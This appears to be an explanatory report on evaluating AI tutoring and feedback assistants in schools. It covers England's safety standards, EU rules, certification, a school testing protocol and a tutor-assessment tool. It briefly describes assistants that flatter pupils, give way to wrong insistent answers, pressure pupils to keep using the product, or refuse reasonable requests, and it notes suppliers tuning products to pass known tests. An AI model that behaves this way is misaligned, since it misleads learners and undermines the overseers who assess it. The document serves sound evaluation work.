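| Reviewer reads 1 session in 20 | £0.06 |
| No review | Less than £0.01 |

Having a tutor approve every message cut costs by only about 14%, because the tutor's time accounts for nearly all of the cost. At Michigan, FeedbackWriter saved no marking time, although students got more feedback. The large savings come from removing the reviewer, which a school with a tight budget will be tempted to do once approval rates look high.

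### Why supervised results do not carry over

The LearnLM results come from tutors and the model working together. Tutors changed about a quarter of the model's drafts, so in a typical session of about eight messages, a pupil would usually receive about two that a tutor had edited or rewritten. Many of those edits stopped LearnLM from questioning a pupil who was ready to move on. Without them, some pupils might have given up, and the 66.2% success rate on the next topic might have been lower.

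Even the error rate could change without human review, because the model wrote each new draft in response to a conversation that a human tutor had already corrected. If an unsupervised model misreports a pupil's answer, the pupil may reply in confusion, and the model then has to respond to that reply.

Human involvement seems to matter more generally. Langreo (2026), in *When Does AI Help Most With Tutoring?*, reports that a human tutor's involvement is a key factor in whether AI-assisted tutoring works. Cambridge University Press & Assessment's *AI mathematics tutors weaker than human counterparts* describes a study in which AI mathematics teaching was largely accurate but less effective than one-to-one human tuition. Trials in which students used an assistant unsupervised have had mixed results, including losses in Maryland and gains across 19 universities.

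The second Eedi trial won't show how the AI tutor performs alone, because human tutors supervise both versions being tested. *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics* (Eedi Labs, 2026), the trial's registration, describes a comparison of these two versions with human tutors and with fixed content. The trial uses a standardized mathematics test, which measures learning better than pupils' performance on the next question on the platform. A trial could measure the effect of supervision by assigning some pupils to the same AI tutor without it. To limit the risk, researchers could start with older pupils and with topics on which independent reviewers had found few errors in the drafts that tutors approved unchanged.

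## Checks before schools and universities deploy an assistant

Few schools can run a trial before they buy an assistant, so most have to decide from the supplier's documents, official standards and whatever tests their own staff can manage. Assurance, the work that justifies confidence in a product, consists of these checks and monitoring once students start using it.

### England's product safety standards

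England has an unusually detailed official list of what AI products for schools should do. The Department for Education published the first version, *Generative AI product safety expectations*, in January 2025. A year later it renamed the expectations "standards" and added sections on cognitive development, emotional and social development, mental health, and manipulation. It also told suppliers to build filters into their products instead of relying on add-ons, as the law firm Stone King notes in *The DfE updates its Gen AI product safety standards*.

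The current document, *Generative AI*, is guidance, not law. It makes the company that deals with the school responsible for the whole product, including any model it rents from someone else. The table lists the main requirements, how a school could test them, and what the document does not specify.

| Area | Main requirement | A possible test | What has no threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence for claims | Back every claim with "robust and transparent evidence" | Ask for the study and check what it measured | How strong the evidence must be |
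| Filtering | Block harmful content throughout a conversation, including in images, other languages and misspelled words | Send harmful requests early and late in long chats | How many may get through |
| Alerts | Tell the safeguarding lead about possible disclosures | Send invented disclosures and time the alerts | How many the product may miss, and how many false alarms it may raise |
| New versions | Test each new version or model before release | Ask for the results, by version | How much testing is sufficient |
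| Governance | Assess each product's risks and handle complaints formally | Read the assessment and file a test complaint | What level of risk is acceptable |
| Cognitive development | Start with hints and show a full solution only after a genuine attempt | Ask for the answer at once, then after typing nonsense | What counts as genuine |
| Emotional development | Avoid implying personhood, and limit time on the product | Search transcripts for claims of feelings, and try to pass the time limit | How long a session may last |
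| Mental health | Detect distress and direct the pupil to human help | Send plain and indirect signs of distress | How many signs the product may miss |
| Manipulation | Avoid flattery, false confidence and pressure to keep using the product | Insist on a wrong answer, then try to leave | How much praise becomes flattery |

Some requirements can be checked with a yes-or-no test. The product should confirm the safeguarding lead's contact details before anyone can activate it, and a pupil should not be able to get past a hard time limit. A technician could check both in an afternoon.

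Most of the important requirements can be met to different degrees. Filters should work "effectively and reliably", but a supplier could claim to comply with a filter that stops 95% of harmful requests or one that stops 99.9%. The standards also say that reports should not overburden staff, but otherwise let suppliers choose how to balance missed disclosures against false alarms.

The new sections reflect the education secretary's view, set out in the Department for Education's *Education Secretary speech at Global AI Safety Summit*, that pupils learn when they make a genuine effort before they get help. By default, products should therefore withhold complete worked examples as well as answers, although research has found that worked examples help many beginners. Products should also report when pupils rely on the software to think for them. The official list of signs includes pasting text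 into an answer box, but a pupil who drafted the answer in a word processor would also do this.

The section on mental health lists signs of distress that include spikes in night-time use and repeated refusals to end a session. These signs could identify a pupil in crisis, but they could also flag one who is just studying for an exam the next morning. Teachers should also receive reports on how much each pupil uses the product and how personal the conversations become, without seeing the messages themselves. A school needs to decide who reads these reports before turning them on.

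The largest gap in the standards for feedback assistants is accuracy. Products should perform as intended and should not mislead users, but the standards set no limit on how often a comment may be wrong. A supplier could claim that its assistant complies even if it made as many errors as the one in Munich.

It is also not entirely clear which sections apply to written feedback. The document puts personalised feedback on students' work under the use case "assessment and analytics". The sections for learner-facing products list several use cases, such as chatbots and writing aids, but not that one. These lists are explicitly not exhaustive, so software that sends comments to pupils should still count as learner-facing. A school should ask the supplier to confirm in writing which sections it has applied.

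### Who verifies a claim to comply

No outside body currently has to check a supplier's claim to meet England's standards. Teachmate (2026), which sells an AI platform for teachers, published a table of how it meets each standard nine days after the January update. Its chief executive and chief technology officer had worked with the department on the standards, so they knew the requirements well, but the table was still the company's assessment of its own product.

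Other suppliers may be further behind. Davies (2026), in *Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations*, welcomed the new sections but suspected that many tools already in schools would not yet meet them. The EDDS Institute told Parliament in written evidence that certification and procurement rely heavily on vendors' own documents, and that independent checks of how systems behave are still limited.

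The government has since changed its position on certification. It had rejected calls for clear standards for classroom technology and offered only to "consider consulting" on a scheme for generative AI, according to the 5Rights Foundation's *UK government declines to introduce EdTech standards as classroom tech expands unchecked*. On 10 November 2026 it published proposals for a certification scheme. *Ed tech certification scheme* (Lucas, 2026) reports that the education department would run the scheme itself and that ministers may make it compulsory if too few companies join. The proposals cover AI tutors, according to Tes' *DfE sets out edtech safety standards* (2026).

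Schools would still have to test a certified assistant, because certification would focus on safety and would not show that the assistant's feedback is accurate or that pupils learn from it. Powell, in *School Issued Devices Should Not Rely on Filtering Alone*, similarly describes an existing accreditation scheme for school internet filters as useful but "not a guarantee", and notes that it covers filtering but not monitoring.

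Certifiers will also have to decide what the standards mean in practice. In September and October 2026, the department and Oxford researchers used the University of Oxford's *Call for Submissions* to collect invented examples of products that comply, fail or fall in between. One hard case might be a tutor that shows a full solution after a pupil types "idk" three times, because the pupil may be avoiding the work or may not know how to begin.

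### Rules and practice elsewhere

The European Union's AI Act treats some educational AI as high-risk, including systems that evaluate learning outcomes, even if the results are only used to guide what the student does next. An assistant that marks work or chooses problems based on a student's results is probably high-risk, while one that only answers questions about lecture notes may not be.

Companies that supply high-risk systems will have to manage risks, keep technical records, allow for human oversight and declare how accurate the system is. The Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy but doesn't specify a figure. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them to 2 December 2027. Even then, suppliers of educational systems will generally assess their own compliance. The main difference from England is that a false declaration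 can lead to a fine.

Two other parts of the Act already apply. Since February 2025, the Act has banned AI that infers students' emotions from biometric data such as faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons. A spoken tutor in the EU therefore can't infer from a pupil's voice that they are bored. The ban doesn't cover emotions inferred from the meaning of typed messages, which products should check for signs of distress under England's standards. Since August 2026, chatbots have also had to make it clear to users that they are dealing with AI.

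School districts in the United States largely make their own decisions about generative AI, and they have reached opposite ones. New York City and Los Angeles moved to restrict it in classrooms in the late summer of 2026, while Miami-Dade has given Google's Gemini to more than 105,000 high-school students, according to Accelerate's *Classroom AI Is Finally Being Put to the Test* (2026). All three districts had much the same limited evidence to go on.

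A public body can also build its own assistant. *AI in education*, from England's Oak National Academy, describes Aila, a lesson-planning assistant that Oak developed with feedback from teachers. Because teachers use Aila to prepare lessons, they can correct its mistakes before pupils see them. Building an assistant gives a school system control over its design and data, but the same organization then develops and evaluates it, so outside testing matters just as much.

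Many universities send suppliers a questionnaire. A common one in North America is the Higher Education Community Vendor Assessment Toolkit, which covers security, privacy and, more recently, AI. The answers can show where student data go and who can read them, but they are the supplier's own account and reveal little about whether the assistant can explain a concept such as the median.

A pilot provides evidence about what the assistant does. Maryland's randomized trial was unusually ambitious, since most universities try a product in a few courses and ask students what they thought. England's Department for Education is preparing a testbed for school technology. The application form, *Expression of Interest*, asks companies for any evidence of impact, including earlier evaluations. The scoping report, *Approaches to developing the education technology (EdTech) impact testbed*, warns that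 schools without timely evidence may buy tools that don't work as promised or that do unintended harm.

A school that asks a supplier for evidence should check that the evidence covers the AI itself. Accelerate cites the reviewers EdReports, who observed that evidence for an established product rarely applies to recently added AI features. For example, a 2019 trial of a practice website can't show that a chatbot added since then works.

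### A test that a school can run

Suppose a secondary school is considering an assistant that comments on algebra homework for pupils aged 13 and 14. A small team of teachers could test it in eight steps.

1. **State the purpose.** "Improve mathematics" is too vague to test. A better statement is "Point out the first mistake in a pupil's solution to a linear equation and give a hint, but not the answer." This tells the testers that a correct full solution counts as a failure.

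2. **Collect real student work.** The team draws 300 answers at random from last year's homework and removes the names. If pupils will submit photos of handwriting, the test should use photos too. Pupils own the copyright in their work, so the contract should stop the supplier from keeping these answers to train or improve its product.

3. **Add hard cases.** Ordinary homework contains few of the situations in which assistants fail badly. The team writes a separate set with crossed-out lines, unusual but valid methods, and correct answers reached by faulty reasoning. It also writes messages from pupils who demand the answer, insist that they are right, or mention self-harm in the middle of a problem.

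4. **Fix the pass marks.** The team does this before seeing any results, because it is easy to excuse nine errors when the limit was going to be eight.

5. **Repeat runs.** The team submits some answers several times, on the same settings that pupils will use. A comment that is right once and wrong twice is not safe to send.

6. **Have teachers score blind.** Two teachers score each comment without knowing whether it came from the assistant, a competing product or a colleague. Including colleagues' comments also shows how often teachers make mistakes, which is a fairer comparison than perfection. Style may still give the source away, so the team should remove obvious clues such as emojis and standard greetings.

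7. **Pilot.** A few classes use the assistant for half a term. This reveals problems that a desk test can't, such as pupils who never open the feedback or alerts that go to a teacher who has left the school.

8. **Monitor.** Each month, staff score a new random sample and review complaints. One named person has the authority to switch the assistant off.

The pass marks might look like this. A school with younger pupils or no human review might want stricter ones.

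| Quality | Test | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Comments on 300 random answers | At most 8 with a false statement |
| Consistency | 50 of those answers, five runs each | The same verdict every time for at least 47 |
| Over-helping | 100 requests for the answer before any attempt | At most 5 full solutions |
| Sycophancy | 50 pupils who are right and 50 who are wrong, all equally insistent | At most 3 wrong verdicts after the pupil objects |
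| Missed distress | 300 different messages that show distress | Every pupil directed to a person |

The limit of eight errors in 300 is a rate of 2.7%, but an assistant that passes may have a higher true error rate. An assistant with a true rate of 5% would average 15 errors in a sample of this size and would make eight or fewer less than 5% of the time, so a pass gives the school good reason to believe that the true rate is below 5%. An assistant with a true rate of 2% would pass about 85% of the time, and one as inaccurate as the Munich system would almost never pass.

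### What 300 tests without a failure can show

For a serious failure, such as missing a threat of suicide, the only acceptable pass mark is zero. But a clean result doesn't prove that the failure rate is zero. If the assistant fails with probability p on each test, and the tests are independent, its chance of getting through 300 of them without a failure is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The highest rate that fits reasonably well with a clean result is the one at which this chance falls to 5%:

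(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

After 300 tests without a failure, a school can be 95% confident only that the assistant's failure rate is below about 1%. A rate of 1% would mean 100 failures in 10,000 messages. When no test fails, dividing 3 by the number of tests gives this approximate upper limit.

| Tests | Failures | Highest plausible rate (95% confidence) | Failures in 10,000 messages at that rate |
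|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 9.5% | 950 |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% | 100 |
| 300 | 1 | 1.6% | 160 |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% | 10 |

The result applies only to the kind of message tested. The school's 1,000 pupils send 20,000 messages a week, two of them real disclosures, which comes to 800,000 messages and 80 disclosures over a 40-week school year. If the 300 tests were ordinary homework questions, a 1% failure rate would allow 8,000 failures a year, and the school would still not know how well the assistant handles disclosures. If they were realistic disclosures, the same rate would mean less than one missed disclosure a year. Testing rare but serious situations separately gives the school far more protection for the same effort.

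The tests also have to be independent. Sending 30 messages ten times each produces 300 replies, but if the assistant treats each message the same way every time, the school learns no more than it would from 30 tests and can rule out only failure rates above 9.5%. Slightly reworded messages have a similar weakness, so the 300 disclosures should differ in what the pupil reveals, how directly, and at what point in the conversation.

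A school may not have time to write 300 disclosures, and its staff shouldn't have to read that many alone. Schools in the same district could share a set, or a certification body could maintain one. The set should stay secret, because a supplier that knows the messages can fix only the assistant's replies to them.

### A tool with five metrics and 20 measures

Software can help with the scoring. In *Calibrating Trustworthiness*, Coscia, Duwal and colleagues (2026) describe a tool they built over a year with the developers of a digital textbook for adult learners. After each page, students write a summary. If it isn't good enough, an AI tutor asks them questions about a passage and then advises them on how to revise. The tool checks that advice for 20 kinds of fault, grouped into five metrics.

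| Metric | Measures | Example of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Misinformation, hallucination | Saying that a case study proves cause and effect when the chapter says it can't |
| Diplomacy | Sycophancy, adversarial factuality, emotional awareness | Agreeing with a student's claim that the chapter contradicts |
| Disposition | Redirection, generalization, preference bias, feedback, alignment | Giving praise or advice that is not specific |
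| Learning methods | Socratic questioning, scaffolding, connections, metacognition, self-explanation | Supplying an answer instead of guiding the student to it |
| Response quality | Certainty, readability, subjectivity, participation, diversity | Using too many difficult words |

Most of the measures for truthfulness, diplomacy and disposition work in three stages. First, GPT-5 extracts each claim that the tutor or student makes. A smaller model then compares the claim with the textbook passage, the student's summary and the conversation, and decides whether each text supports it, contradicts it or does neither. Finally, GPT-5 finds the words that justify the decision, so that a person can check it. The developers had said they would not act on a warning they couldn't check.

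For example, if the tutor mentions a statistical test that the chapter neither supports nor contradicts, the tool reports a hallucination. If the student makes an unsupported claim and the tutor agrees with it, the tool reports sycophancy. For the five learning methods, GPT-5 acts as a judge and checks for breaches of four written principles per method. The measures of response quality use simpler features, such as a readability formula.

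Twelve specialists who build educational software tested the tool on pairs of replies to 30 real student conversations, choosing the better reply in each pair. They saw the tool's warnings for half of the pairs. Coscia and colleagues report that the specialists agreed with each other more when they could see the warnings, and that they noticed risks they had previously overlooked.

However, more agreement does not necessarily mean better judgement. If all 12 people see the same warning beside the same reply, the warning may lead them to agree even when it is wrong. Four of them had also helped to design the tool. Planting known faults, as in the test for human reviewers, would be a stronger check.

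Some of the definitions would also need to change before a school could use the tool. Because the textbook passage is the standard of truth, a correct fact from outside the chapter counts as a hallucination, while an error that the tutor copies from the book does not. Under the redirection measure, contradicting a student who is on topic counts as a fault, so a tutor could lose marks for correcting the bracket mistake.

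The team left out measures of privacy and most measures of safety, partly because the students were adults. It also removed six of 36 conversations because the students had made little effort or been antagonistic. Leaving them out makes sense for improving advice to willing students, but a school would need to include such conversations in its checks. It could then use the tool to sort hundreds of replies for teachers to check, instead of relying on the tool alone to decide which assistant passes.

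### Why a new model needs a new test

A test result applies only to the combination of model, instructions, filters, settings and course material that was tested. Suppliers usually tune the instructions and filters by trial and error with one model. When they replace that model, an instruction such as "do not reveal the answer" may work less well or make the assistant refuse reasonable requests. The new model may be better on average and still fail on messages that the old one handled well.

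An update can change which comments are wrong without changing the total number of errors. Suppose the old and new versions each make six errors in 300 comments, which is within the school's limit of eight. If only one error is the same, the update has fixed five comments and broken five others. Staff who had learned to watch for the old errors would now be checking for the wrong ones. The school can find these changes by running both versions on the same 300 answers.

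Newer models did not consistently improve on the old feedback in the University of Wollongong's tests, and a lower reasoning setting sharply reduced one Gemini model's reliability. A supplier can change the model or the setting without changing what teachers see on screen. England's standards expect suppliers to test new versions before release, but a school can't tell when there is a new version unless the supplier announces it.

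The school's contract with the supplier should name the exact model and settings, require notice of any change, and let the school keep the old version until it has finished testing the new one. After a minor update, the school could rerun the hard cases and a few dozen ordinary answers. For a new model, it should repeat the whole test with some new material, since the supplier may have adjusted the product to pass the original test. If a supplier updates its model every month and won't give notice, the school will be relying on test results for a version it no longer uses.

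### Waiting for trials or starting under supervision

Even a thorough test can't show whether pupils will learn more. A school can wait for trials to answer that question, or start using an assistant under supervision in the meantime.

The case for waiting is that a bad tool can do lasting harm before anyone notices. In Turkey, the harm from an unrestricted chatbot showed up only in the exam. A habit may also be hard to reverse once a whole school has adopted it. In October 2026, Ian Bauckham, head of England's exams regulator, warned against "undiscriminating" use of AI and drew a comparison with the harm from giving young people unlimited access to smartphones. He called outsourcing students' thinking to AI an "assault" on human potential, according to Tes' *Ofqual chief warns against 'undiscriminating' AI use in schools* (2026). He objects to careless use, which doesn't rule out a small,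 closely watched pilot.

The argument for starting early is that waiting also has drawbacks, especially for pupils whose families can't pay for a tutor. England's government hopes AI tutoring will help disadvantaged pupils, and in June 2026 it chose six companies to develop tools for schools, as Computer Weekly's *Six companies selected as AI tutoring development partners* (2026) reports. The school inspectorate, Ofsted, took the title of its 2025 study of early adopters from a similar argument: "The biggest risk is doing nothing". Trials are also slow. Suppliers have often replaced the model used in a trial by the time its results are published, and in the meantime many pupils use ordinary chatbots that no school has checked.

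*Talk to us before rolling out AI tools, tutors tell DfE* (Kenney, 2026) reports that the tutors' professional body wants the government to consult tutors before it introduces AI tools, because it fears the tools will lack human oversight. The concern is reasonable, even though tutors have a commercial interest, because the strongest results from British schools came from an AI tutor that sent only messages a person had approved.

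Some of the evidence that cautious schools are waiting for is coming. During the 2025–26 school year, Accelerate commissioned independent evaluations of AI tools that covered about 21,000 students in 14 states, and in September it promised to publish a summary of every study, including disappointing ones. The companies and districts agreed to take part before they knew the results, which makes it harder to withhold a poor result. But the studies compare students who used a tool with similar students who did not, so, like the Goblins study, they can't rule out differences in motivation. Companies that volunteer for an evaluation may also have better products than those that don't.

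Supervised early use of an assistant is easier to defend for older students, for subjects in which teachers can quickly check the feedback, and for tools that the school can switch off without disrupting lessons. Waiting makes more sense for young children, for open-ended conversations that no adult reads, and for any product whose supplier won't allow a test.

A school that starts early can also help produce the missing evidence. If it has 12 classes and licences for six, it can choose the six at random, give all 12 the same exam, without AI, at the end of term, and then let the other six begin. Twelve classes are too few to detect a small gain, but 20 schools that did the same and combined their results could detect one.
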